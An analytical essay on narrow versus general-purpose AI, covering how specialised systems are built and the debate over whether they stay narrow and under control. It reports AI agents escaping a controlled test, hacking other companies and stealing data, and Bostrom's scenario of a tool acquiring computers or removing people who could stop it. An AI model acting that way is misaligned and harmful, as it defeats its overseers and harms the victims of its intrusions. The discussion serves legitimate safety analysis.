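# Specialised AI in health care, engineering, exploration and construction, and whether it can be kept narrow

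## What makes an AI system narrow

Narrow AI is software that does one kind of task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the examples of ranking web pages, identifying animals and playing chess. Its opposite is general-purpose AI, which can do many unrelated tasks. The best-known kind is the large language models behind chatbots, which learn from enormous quantities of text. The same model can draft a contract, correct a computer program and explain a blood test. "Specialised system" is a looser term for any AI system that a company builds or sells for one field or task, whatever kind of model it uses.

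Until a few years ago, nearly all AI in practical use was narrow. Leading general-purpose systems now pass licensing exams in law and medicine, and Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using such systems at almost a billion. This has led to a dispute about what to build. Some people propose that society make AI for particular jobs (reading scans, testing designs, finding ore, driving excavators) and not build systems that can do almost anything. Others expect general systems to outperform and replace the specialised ones. A third group would allow general models but restrict what people may use each one for. These groups often mean different things by "narrow".

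### How a model learns, and where it fails

Nearly all the systems in dispute are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Those strengths make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. A modern model has millions or billions of parameters, and developers don't set them by hand. They collect examples, called training data, and run them through the network. Whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the parameters hold whatever patterns helped with the examples. In a network for images, the early layers typically come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and the later ones to faces or whole objects.

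A model's parameters reflect its training examples, so it can do badly on inputs unlike them. Engineers call this out-of-distribution failure. If a hospital buys a new scanner, or begins to serve patients whom the training data barely covered, a program that worked well last year may start to miss diagnoses.

The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), from Google Research and Google DeepMind, describes a family of medical models. The smaller version, with four billion parameters, was trained on more than 32 million captioned image patches from microscope slides. It answered 69.8 per cent of Google's own multiple-choice questions about such images correctly. On CRC100k, a public collection of tissue images not used in its development, it scored 32.8 out of 100 on weighted F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The researchers then trained it further on examples from that collection,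 in a single pass, and the score rose to 94.5. The two tests differ in their tissues and answer categories, so some of the rise may come from the model learning the collection's labels rather than getting better at recognising tissue. Even so, a user who relied on the first score would have overestimated how well the model would do on CRC100k without the further training.

A narrow system will usually give an answer even when it has no basis for one. A program that scores chest X-rays, for example, will score a photograph of a cat unless somebody has added a check on its inputs.

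### Narrow data, narrow ability, narrow use

An AI system can be narrow in its training data, its ability or its use. It is narrow in ability if it cannot do tasks outside its field, however anyone prompts or uses it. It is narrow in use if it could do more but its maker permits or configures it to do only certain things. These three kinds of narrowness often occur together, which is probably why people rarely distinguish them.

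A simple mammogram reader is narrow in its training, its use and its abilities. Developers train a network on breast X-rays with known outcomes, and the finished program takes an image and returns a number for how suspicious it looks. Clinics use it for screening. It can't be prompted to translate a letter, because it doesn't accept text and can produce only a number.

Narrow ability does not require narrow data, though. MedSigLIP, the part of MedGemma that turns pictures into numerical summaries, learned from general web images as well as from 33 million medical ones. Google's researchers fitted a simple statistical formula on top of those summaries to sort photographs of the retina into five grades of diabetic eye disease. Whoever uses that grader gets one of five grades and nothing else, although its training data ranged far outside medicine. (A programmer with access to the inner part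 could attach a different formula and get a different tool, so the narrowness here belongs to the finished grader and not to everything inside it.)

Protein-structure predictors are harder to classify. Programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold use a protein's sequence of building blocks to predict the shape it folds into. Their training data are narrow, consisting of biological sequences and known structures, but experts disagree about whether the ability is narrow. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, describes a 2023 scheme by Morris and colleagues in which protein-structure prediction is a standard example of a narrow capability. Bengio and colleagues list AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because scientists can adapt such models to other work, including predicting which proteins interact, finding where small molecules bind, and designing ring-shaped protein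 fragments.

Morris and colleagues describe the task AlphaFold performs, while Bengio and colleagues count the tasks that scientists can build on it, so they do not seem to disagree about what it does. AlphaFold is narrow in ability if that means it cannot work outside its field, though its field is wide. Its use need not be narrow, since the same predicted structure can help a vaccine designer or a plant breeder.

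The third case is an assistant that answers doctors' questions. A company takes a large language model, instructs it to deal only with clinical matters, connects it to a library of guidelines and journal articles, and sells it to hospitals. Its training data and abilities are broad, and only its use is narrow. If a doctor asks it for a limerick, it may decline because of its instructions, but the ability to write one is still in its parameters. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) classifies a system as general-purpose if it is based on a general-purpose model. By that rule, the doctors' assistant is in the same category as an ordinary chatbot and a different one from the mammogram reader, even though a hospital might buy both the assistant and the mammogram reader as medical AI.

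So the argument that specialised AI is safe because it cannot do much else applies to the mammogram reader but not to the assistant. The argument for the assistant's safety would have to be that its restrictions hold.

### Generality, autonomy and capability

An AI system is narrow when it has low generality, which means it can do only a small range of tasks. Capability is how well a system does its tasks, and autonomy is how far it acts without a person directing it. These three properties vary separately. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep The Future Human*, which argues against building AI that could replace humans, gives an example of each on its own. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general, but neither capable nor autonomous. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is highly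 capable but narrow.

Self-driving cars show that a narrow system can have a great deal of autonomy, since a robotaxi drives through city traffic with nobody at the wheel. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which concerns general-purpose AI, excludes them as narrow systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to a two-way split between "narrow" and "general" and use five levels, the highest being a system that can do every cognitive task a human can. They put Waymo's robotaxis at level two because driving and navigation already involve several tasks. A graded scale seems better, and it can also accommodate the protein predictor without forcing it into one of two categories.

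An AI system's generality comes mostly from training, while its autonomy depends much more on what developers do afterwards. An agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal and acts through software or machines. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI agents, attributes an agent's autonomy to how its developers configure it, not to the tools it can use. The same language model can answer one question and stop, or run inside a coding agent such as Claude Code, which can carry out a long series of actions from a single prompt.

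The term "tool AI" is broader than narrow AI, though readers easily take the two as synonyms. Keep The Future Human locates the danger in systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once, and uses "tool AI" for systems that fall short of that combination and remain under human control. These include narrow systems, general systems that only answer questions, and general systems that work at a human level but no higher. Tool AI can still do harm, and the essay compares it to a chainsaw, whereas it compares systems that combine all three properties to a pet tiger.

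### Four ways to build a specialised system

A developer who wants a system for one field can train a model from scratch or adapt a general one by fine-tuning it, giving it documents and instructions, or shrinking it until it can do little outside that field. The choice largely determines how much general ability the system has.

Training from scratch means starting with random parameters and adjusting them only on examples from the field. A network trained only on mammograms has no material from which to learn about contracts or cookery. The method needs plenty of data from the field, and for some tasks even that may not be enough. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) demonstrates this with a puzzle in which a network sees a string of ones and zeros and must report whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even. The hard version covered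 16 positions, and four easy versions covered four of those positions each. Of 40 networks trained on the easy and hard versions together, 27 learned the hard one within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the hard version alone did. The easy versions had apparently supplied the intermediate steps. The researchers call the puzzle fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad body of text, so the result shows that such tasks can exist but not how common they are.

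Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on broad data and trains it further on a smaller set of examples from one field, adjusting its existing parameters. A large model made for this sort of reuse is called a foundation model. Michaud and colleagues describe fine-tuning as the typical way developers now make a model for a particular domain.

MedGemma was made this way from Gemma 3, a general model that Google released for anyone to download. For the smaller MedGemma, the researchers first trained the image-reading part further on a mixture weighted 2 per cent to medical images and 98 per cent to the original general data. They then retrained the language part on a mixture with medical images at 10 per cent, and used medical questions and images in the last stage of training. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemma 3 scored 50.7 per cent and MedGemma scored 64.4. On grading retinal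 photographs, Gemma 3 scored 14.4 per cent, worse than choosing among the five grades at random, and MedGemma scored 64.9.

MedGemma kept most of its parent model's general ability. On MMLU Pro, a difficult exam across many academic subjects, the smaller MedGemma scored 39.1 per cent against its parent's 43.6. The larger, 27-billion-parameter version scored 60.2 against 67.5, and on Global MMLU Lite, a similar multilingual test, 74.5 against 75.1. Google's researchers mixed in general data to preserve this ability. They also note that many medically specialised models do poorly on non-medical tasks, so fine-tuning can reduce general ability far more than it did here. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a successor built in much the same way, again with general data included.

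Retrieval leaves the model's parameters unchanged. When a doctor asks a question, ordinary software searches a chosen collection, such as treatment guidelines, and gives the model the passages it finds, along with the question and some standing instructions. The model writes its answer from that material. The *MedGemma Technical Report* found that an instruction alone, "You are a helpful medical assistant", could improve general models' scores. The model is not retrained, so it keeps all its general ability. The product is narrow because of the instructions and software around the model, which may include filters that block unwanted questions or answers.

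Shrinking means making a smaller model that keeps the wanted skill, either by cutting parts out of a large one (pruning) or by training a small model to imitate the large one's outputs on material from the field (distillation). Michaud and colleagues pruned a language model with about a billion parameters and retrained it on Python code. They measured how well it predicted Python but did not test what else it could still do, which they list as a limitation. A smaller model may therefore still have skills outside its intended field.

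| Route | What happens in training | General ability left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From scratch | Random parameters, adjusted on data from the field | Little or none outside the field |
| Fine-tuning | A general model's parameters shift on data from the field | Often most of it; depends on the mixture of data |
| Retrieval and instructions | Nothing; documents and rules surround the model | All of it |
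| Shrinking | Developers cut a general model down, or a small one imitates it | Uncertain without tests outside the field |

Commercial products can combine these methods, for instance by fine-tuning a model and then adding retrieval. A buyer cannot tell from the label "medical AI" which methods the maker used.

A network trained only on scans starts out narrow, and people reasonably ask whether it will become more general as it improves. A system fine-tuned from a general model, however, is general from the start. MedGemma, for example, could answer exam questions far from medicine when Google released it. Keeping such a system narrow depends on whether its makers can remove its general abilities or, failing that, keep people from using them.

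## The case for building only specialised systems

Some people would avoid the problem of restraining general systems by not building them. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a conference in Lisbon that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). AGI usually means AI that can do virtually any mental task at least as well as a person. Tegmark wants society to build tool AI instead, and the Future of Life Institute, which he heads, has called on governments and companies to do so. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he described tools as AI that people can control "by definition". His examples were tools for curing cancer and eliminating traffic accidents.

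A definition can't make an actual system controllable, though, so the case for building only specialised AI has to rest on claims about the world. There are five:

1. The danger comes mainly from systems that are general, autonomous and highly capable all at once.
2. Specialised systems can provide most of the benefits that people want from AI.
3. Specialised systems can be good enough that people choose them over general ones.
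4. Specialised systems stay narrow as they improve.
5. Developers and governments can enforce limits on them.

The reason for giving up general systems is the danger they pose. If the claims about benefits and quality are true, little is lost by giving them up. If specialised systems also stay narrow and the limits hold, the arrangement can last. The main advocates each defend some of these claims, but they disagree about others.

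### Where the danger lies

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who wrote Keep The Future Human, wants society to stop short of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, because such a system could work around its operators in whatever field gave it an advantage. Without generality, a system can be far better than any person at Go but contain no information about the computers it runs on. Without autonomy, it can only make suggestions, which a person can refuse to carry out. Without high capability, it is unlikely to outwit the people watching it.

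Michaud and colleagues add that a system needs a wide range of skills to operate autonomously in the world, so people may be less likely to lose control of a collection of narrow tools. They present this as one of their more imaginative reasons for studying narrow AI, and their experiments don't test it.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its experimental agents had escaped a test that was meant to be controlled and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Tegmark cited the incident in *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, a Democracy Now! interview from 30 July. He described a single agent that spent four and a half days on its task and eventually found that its best route was to hack its way onto the open internet and then into other organisations, where it took over computer clusters and stole data. He said the incident had not caused enormous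 harm, but called it a "canary in the coal mine". He contrasted such agents with chatbots that only answer questions, and with narrow machines such as his childhood pocket calculator.

The incident is good evidence that capable general agents can break through the limits their developers set, but weaker evidence that building only narrow systems would have prevented the attack. An autonomous agent specialised in breaking into computers might have done much the same. Tegmark's demands in the interview don't require narrow systems either. He asked for safety standards that companies must meet before release, as with medicines, and for a ban on AI that improves itself. A general-purpose model could in principle satisfy both.

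### Which property to give up

Advocates of tool AI disagree about what society should do without. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 post, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for doing without autonomous AI. He was criticising a research organisation that hoped to build a superhuman AI with carefully designed goals. He put the chance that such a project would end in disaster above 90 per cent, even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the design.

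Karnofsky's alternative was software that works like Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, change the settings or ignore it. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the best option itself. Karnofsky argued that programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so they can have the program display its best option, with the likely consequences and the alternatives, without acting on it.

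Karnofsky's argument supports limits on an AI's autonomy, not its breadth, because the tool he described could be completely general. He called it a "tool-AGI" and thought it would be extraordinarily useful. His post says less about specialised AI, though he suggested that powerful specialised systems might leave people much better prepared for AGI when it came. He also relied on separating the tool from the instruction to act, but a programmer who can remove that instruction can put it back. He answered that society would need security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

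In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a world of "comprehensive AI services", where a service is a task that a system performs for a client. Some services could have wide knowledge, and some could be agents with bounded jobs. Together they would cover every task that an AGI could do, including developing new services. Drexler saw no need for one self-modifying agent that had all those abilities and pursued its own goals. His slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), labelled the idea "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", meaning that he was mainly forecasting how AI would develop and only partly recommending it.

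Aguirre allows systems that have any two of the three properties, including general question-answering systems, which he calls "oracles". He thinks systems with two of the properties carry a higher risk and will take major efforts to manage. Tegmark set the same limit in a 2025 talk, according to Web Summit's *The 95% AI* (2025), an AI-generated summary. A stricter version of the view would permit only systems with narrow abilities.

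| Position | What society should do without | May a general model that only answers questions exist? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky | General AI that acts on its own calculations | Yes; this is his proposal |
| Drexler | Self-modifying, all-purpose agents, which he thinks unnecessary | Yes, if its task is bounded |
| Keep The Future Human | Systems with all three properties | Yes, with careful management |
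| Strict specialised-only view | All general-purpose models | No |

The disagreement matters because a question-answering model can often be turned into an agent by adding some software. Aguirre recognises this, writing that it may be hard to create a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with a weak ability to plan, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. The strict version avoids this difficulty, but it would rule out every general chatbot, as well as specialised products built on general models, such as MedGemma, which kept most of its parent model's abilities.

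### Benefits without general intelligence

Aguirre claims that tool AI can deliver "(almost) everything" people want from AGI. He points out that some of the most capable AI systems are already fairly narrow, including those that recognise speech, generate images, make scientific predictions and play games. They also tend to be smaller than general models. By his figure, AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that GPT-4, the general model OpenAI released in 2023, did. He pictures physicists and medical researchers remaining in charge of science, with much better instruments. He argues that nobody needs an artificial nuclear physicist because the world already has human ones. The summary of Tegmark's talk lists similar benefits: health care, safer roads, new drugs and materials, and personalised education.

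Parts of this case rely on general models. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks the AI that already existed could power 20 or 30 years of economic growth. Webb was talking about GPT-4 and Claude, both general-purpose models, so his estimate supports a halt to building larger ones but gives little support for building only specialised systems. A personal tutor that can discuss whatever a pupil asks would probably need a general model too. The claim about benefits is therefore easier to defend in Aguirre's version than in the strict one.

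Drexler gives the fullest account of how specialised parts could do general work, using engineering design as one example. Designing a computer chip takes different methods from designing an aircraft structure or synthesising a molecule, so he expects separate systems for each. Some systems would propose designs, and others would screen and compare them. Successful designs would go into a shared library, and experience with the finished products would improve the next round. People would say what they wanted and choose among the proposals. Drexler considers this part of the design work because a design has value only if someone wants it.

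Drexler's other main example concerns a well-known thought experiment in which somebody tells a superintelligent machine to cure cancer, and it steals resources or kidnaps people to experiment on. He replies that nobody would need to hand over cancer research as a single task, because it already consists of many jobs, such as developing techniques, modelling biological systems, running experiments and allocating money. Different systems could take over different jobs, so one that models proteins would have no reason to decide how to recruit test subjects. Physicians, patients and regulators could keep their present roles.

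A person or another system still has to coordinate the specialised systems. Drexler counts coordination as one of the services and says it could give users a seamless interface to the rest. Users might find the result hard to distinguish from a general assistant. The combined system would be general even though each part was bounded, and its safety would depend on how the parts worked together.

### Whether people would choose them

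The existence of specialised systems will not by itself keep general ones out of use, but Drexler thought that ordinary incentives would favour bounded services. People pay for particular results, such as a translated document or a spacecraft design, and no single result requires every ability. Putting all abilities into one agent would make development harder without giving the customer anything more. He concluded that AGI agents "offer no compelling value".

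Efficiency is another reason to choose a specialised system. Michaud and colleagues note that a coding assistant built on a general model carries a lot of knowledge that programmers never use, and they would like smaller networks that keep only the coding skill. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an essay on a web forum, predicts that with equal data and computing power, 1,000 different narrow networks will outperform one AGI on any real business or military objective. It argues that an AGI would take longer to train and check, answer more slowly and use far more computing power. The essay includes no experiment to test this prediction.

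Michaud and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the most competent AI systems in any particular field were general ones, and that the best models for mathematics and coding could also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. Drexler's argument doesn't explain this, because he was comparing services with self-modifying agents. He wrote before general language models came into wide use, and did not consider a hospital's choice between a specialised medical model and a general one that is also good at medicine.

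Aguirre is more cautious about quality. He accepts that narrow systems may fail in unusual cases or have weaknesses that others can exploit. Relatively small AI systems can drive fairly reliably, he notes, but making a car safe enough takes extensive knowledge of the world, even though driving seems a narrow task. One of his answers is a compromise in which developers split their computing budget evenly between general training and a narrower range of skills. Another is to limit computing power by regulation, which would make combining smaller, more transparent components more practical than training one enormous model.

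This makes Aguirre's version much more dependent on enforcement than Drexler's. Rules only have to stop the exceptions if customers prefer specialised systems, but they have to work against market demand if customers prefer general ones. Even Drexler expected somebody to build AGI unless others prevented it, because so many people want it built.

### Staying narrow and under control

Drexler also expected improvement to keep systems narrow. If developers reward a translation system for good translations and penalise it for using computing time, any time it spends on something else lowers its score, so harder optimisation should leave less room for other activity. He wrote that well-optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Developers can also release a version of a system that doesn't keep learning, test it thoroughly and replace it when they have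 a better one.

The argument is plausible for a fixed task with a real penalty for wasted effort. However, it concerns what a system does, which may be much narrower than what it knows. Drexler himself says that knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering could improve a translator. Optimising for a single task may therefore favour broad knowledge, which somebody could later put to another use. The penalty also does not prevent a company from giving the system more tasks. Aguirre expects the opposite tendency from Drexler, writing that pushing very hard on capability, generality or autonomy tends to increase the other two. Both reason from general principles, and settling their disagreement would require evidence from training experiments and from products.

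The forum essay offers a simpler safeguard, which relies on developers' normal practice of freezing a network's parameters when they release it. It argues that the network then can't form new memories, and without them can't carry out a plan with several steps. But coding agents carry out such plans using models with frozen parameters, because the software around the model records earlier steps and feeds the record back in.

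Under Aguirre's demanding standard for control, people must stay closely involved in what a system does and make the important decisions themselves. Where a system acts on its own, its makers must guarantee limits on what it can do. He defines a guarantee as a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. He hopes that mathematical proof will eventually supply some of these guarantees, for example by showing that a person can always shut a system down. At present this works for quite short programs and simple properties, and he calls the larger project very ambitious.

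Aguirre asks whether people can manage powerful tools and answers "a clear...maybe". He thinks they probably can, given the will and enough coordination, at least while the tools remain comparable to the leading systems when he wrote. He uses GPT-4 as his comparison, and it is now more than three years old, so his optimism may not extend to the strongest models of 2026. He also warns that users can usually strip the safety measures from a model once its developer has published the parameters. Drexler says that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services working together might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

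### The cost of waiting

General AI might still be able to do something valuable that no collection of tools could. Aguirre replies that waiting does little harm compared with a catastrophic mistake. Society can build AGI later, once somebody has shown how to do it safely, and almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits, but it may not get another chance if it rushes and loses control. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but he thinks even the best medical advances would be of little use if unstable AI development led to global conflict or the collapse of society.

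Put as a sum, waiting is worthwhile if

(*p* − *q*) × *V* > *b* × *T*

where *p* is the probability of catastrophe if developers go ahead now, *q* is the probability if they wait, *V* is the value of what a catastrophe would destroy, *b* is the benefit lost in each year of delay, and *T* is the number of years. Aguirre gives no figures, but suppose that a ten-year delay cut the probability from 10 per cent to 5. The delay would then be worthwhile if a twentieth of everything at stake was worth more than ten years of the lost benefits. When *V* is the whole human future, even a small reduction in risk can justify a long wait.

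So the argument depends heavily on whether waiting reduces the risk. It might not if researchers make no progress on control in the meantime or if some developers carry on. A country that stopped alone would give up the benefits and gain little safety. Tegmark thinks this objection is overblown when applied to China, because he believes its government would never tolerate a company building something that could overthrow it. He may be right, but a government can misjudge what its companies are building.

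Delay would also harm some people more than others. Somebody with a fatal illness that AGI would have cured in time would die because of the delay, and Aguirre's "almost everyone" leaves that person out. And if general AI could prevent some other disaster, such as a pandemic, delaying it would add to the risk of that disaster while removing a risk from AI.

### From "narrow" to "safe"

A narrow system can be extremely dangerous. A program that could only design pathogens, was trained only on biological data and acted only on request would be narrow in its ability, its data and its use. It might still help a small group kill a very large number of people.

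Michaud and colleagues suggest that narrow systems may have fewer of the capabilities that create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. This is reasonable for a system that reads mammograms or writes Python, because its field does not include those subjects. The argument does not extend to a system built for biology, whose safety depends on what it can do within that field and who can get access to it.

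Advocates of tool AI generally accept this. Karnofsky called tools dangerous, though much safer than agents, and the forum essay says narrow AI carries "immense risks". Aguirre observes that a rich person with bad intentions could already try to hire chemists to develop a new weapon, but would struggle to find enough who were willing. A capable enough tool removes that obstacle, so he wants strong restrictions on which systems developers may release to the public. Drexler suggests monitoring which services a system calls on, so that an overseer could step in if, for example, a system that organises food production started requesting help with making neurotoxins.

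Less dramatic harms don't require generality either. Aguirre worries about AI that impersonates people, and about feeds that learn to hold each user's attention. He also expects tool AI to displace a great many workers over the years, though fewer than AGI would. In all these cases, the system may do exactly what its owner wants. Narrowness helps against a system that escapes its operators' control, but not against operators who intend harm or don't care whether they cause it.

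AI research is perhaps the hardest case for the specialised-only view. A system that only designs and trains other AI systems works in a single field, but the systems it produces could be general. Such systems are central to Drexler's scheme, where they develop new services, and he admits that they would make AGI easier to build. Tegmark wants a red line against AI improving itself without people. A rule based only on how many fields a system works in would allow a system that specialises in AI research.

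## The case that general systems will displace them

Specialised systems could disappear without anybody banning them. If general systems did the same jobs better or more cheaply, customers would switch and developers would stop making the specialised ones. People who expect this make three independent arguments, based on how machines learn, what users want and what development costs.

### General methods and cheap computation

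Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually prove the most effective, by a large margin (*The Bitter Lesson*, 2019). He argues that this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper. The available computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so researchers get better results by building in what human experts know. Over a slightly longer period, much more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those built on expertise.

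Chess researchers spent years trying to build human understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of moves. Programs had similar success at Go about 20 years later, after they combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did far more computation. Sutton writes that in each case the built-in knowledge helped at first but later held back progress.

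Sutton's essay is about methods, while the displacement view is about finished systems. A general method can still produce a specialised system, as it did with the 1997 chess program, which could only play chess. A mammogram reader trained from scratch already follows Sutton's advice, because it learns from examples rather than from rules a radiologist wrote. So the essay alone gives no reason to expect a chatbot to replace the mammogram reader.

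Sutton's argument supports displacement only if restricting a network to one field is itself a kind of built-in human judgement, which more computation will make unnecessary. A network trained on everything might find useful connections that a developer's choice of data would have excluded. Michaud and colleagues showed that this can happen by devising a puzzle that networks learned only when they also trained on easier versions. If it happens often, broadly trained networks will outperform specialised ones even within a single field.

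The record so far is mixed. Richard Ngo, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, observes that AI systems solved several of the field's "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people had expected. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scale keeps winning but asks for which range of problems this holds. Chess and Go are unusually favourable cases, since a program can play itself as often as its owner can afford and the rules decide who won. Data on a rare tumour are limited by the number of patients, which more computing power can't increase.

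Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) question the goal of building general AI in *AI Must Embrace Specialization*. They ask whether even humans are truly general, and call AGI a flawed concept for describing the future of AI.

### Tools that advise and agents that act

The argument from usefulness began as a reply to Karnofsky, who wanted AI to work like Google Maps, showing its best plan and leaving a person to act on it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen thinks users will prefer systems that act. He writes that people want to be at their destination without having to drive, rather than to have good directions.

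A person who must approve every step also slows the system down. Gwern applies Amdahl's law to this delay. If the human step takes a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program takes over each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of the program's decisions. As the software improves, a company therefore gains more by removing the person.

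Human checking may eventually make results worse as well as slower. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

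Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research organisation that Karnofsky had criticised, made a similar point about ordinary software in 2012. A computer doesn't ask its owner before it reallocates memory, and a car doesn't ask before it changes its fuel mixture. People notice the programs that consult them and overlook the far larger number that don't. He also doubted that approval would protect anyone once plans became too complicated to check. If an AI offered a DNA sequence and claimed that the resulting protein would cure cancer, people could not work out for themselves how the protein would fold. (A separate structure predictor could now check that part of the claim, although not whether the protein cures anything.)

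Gwern also claims, more ambitiously, that agents will be better at thinking, not only at acting. His short proof is that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it should never do worse than a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when action is unhelpful. He adds that a system can learn faster if it chooses its own examples. For example, if a blood measurement between 0 and 1 indicates disease above some unknown cut-off, finding the cut-off to within a thousandth takes on the order of 1,000 randomly chosen examples. A system that always asks about the middle of the remaining range needs about ten, because each answer halves the range.

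AlphaGo, the Go program, is Gwern's best evidence. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to professional level. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it could explore positions that never came up in the human games.

But AlphaGo is also a narrow system. The advantages Gwern describes come from autonomy, and a specialised system can have autonomy too, as robotaxis do. His arguments therefore count more against Karnofsky's proposal, which limits only autonomy, than against a strict rule that allows only narrow systems. Several of his examples also involve very limited kinds of action. A program can choose which scan to learn from next without the power to order treatment.

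Drexler answers the point about speed by saying that people can set directions and monitor results without approving each step. He also thinks competition gives organisations little incentive to hand their strategic decisions to AI. His answer on speed seems right for research and design, where a person can review a proposal before anyone builds it. It is less reassuring for high-speed trading, where the damage can grow faster than people can find the fault, as Gwern notes of the losses at the firm Knight Capital.

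A tool may also become more like an agent without a customer demanding it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Gwern quotes at length, that a tool powerful enough to replace an agent would need to plan its own search for answers. That plan might include acquiring computers or removing people who could interrupt the search. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* makes a simpler argument, that when somebody asks a capable tool for the best plan, the best plan may be one that the tool carries out itself.

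### Work that is hard to divide

In his book, Bostrom also considered whether ordinary software could take over so many tasks that nobody would need general intelligence. He thought it infeasible to write a special-purpose program for every task in a modern economy, and expected some of the tasks to change before anybody finished. He saw a great advantage in software that could learn new tasks by itself.

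Drexler's collection of AI services is supposed to meet this need by developing new services on demand. In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019) objects that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo's own post was an example. To write it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise that impression often and draw on wide background knowledge. He couldn't see how to divide that work between a service that understands ideas and another that writes essays. A network might still develop separate parts internally, but he expects a division that people design and understand to perform worse than one that the network learns without those constraints. This resembles Sutton's argument, but concerns a system's structure instead of its knowledge.

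Even where people can divide the work, different services may need the same skills. Humans use much the same mental faculties for most tasks, and Ngo thinks it would be more efficient to put shared faculties into one system that learns new tasks quickly than to keep retraining many separate ones. Something also has to decide which services to combine for an unfamiliar job. It would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow long plans, so it could be general and hard to control even if every other service were narrow.

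Drexler answers that developers can best build broad abilities by combining well-focused ones. In a later essay, *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he points to products in which one model directs several specialised agents, and suggests that being a generalist is becoming a specialised role. According to a 2026 newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, the start-up Noeri claims that its own research shows a small model directing other models and tools can outperform the leading general models. But the "specialised agents" in such a system may be copies of one general model with different instructions, in which case only their use is narrow.

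Advocates of specialised AI also reply that the indivisible work can be left to people. A collection of tools doesn't need to be able to run a company if a human chief executive can use them. Ngo doubts that this arrangement would last. Once the chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company has no reason to keep that person, and may connect its narrow systems into one that pursues a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous. Ngo is still broadly sympathetic to Drexler's view of the period before then, and finds it plausible that bounded services will replace people at most mentally demanding jobs well before any single system surpasses humans at nearly everything.

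### Sharing one cost among many fields

The argument from cost starts from the fact that developers can reuse a general model. Suppose that training one costs *F*, adapting it to a field costs *a*, and building a specialised system from scratch costs *S*. For *n* fields, the general route costs *F* + *na* and the specialised route costs *nS*. As long as *S* is larger than *a*, the general route is cheaper when

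*n* > *F* / (*S* − *a*)

For example, using invented figures, if *F* is $1 billion, *S* is $50 million and *a* is $5 million, each field saves $45 million and the general model pays for itself at the 23rd field.

| Number of fields | General model, adapted to each | Separate system for each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1,005 million | $50 million |
| 22 | $1,110 million | $1,100 million |
| 23 | $1,115 million | $1,150 million |
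| 100 | $1,500 million | $5,000 million |

In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Matthew Barnett (2023) gives a more extreme hypothetical, in which automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to build plus $1 billion for each task. The costs are equal for one task, and the general model is cheaper for two or more. Barnett concludes that automation could spread across the economy quickly, instead of reaching one task after another over decades. The example assumes that building a system to do one task well costs almost as much as building a general one. This is plainly false for reading mammograms, though it might be true for running a company.

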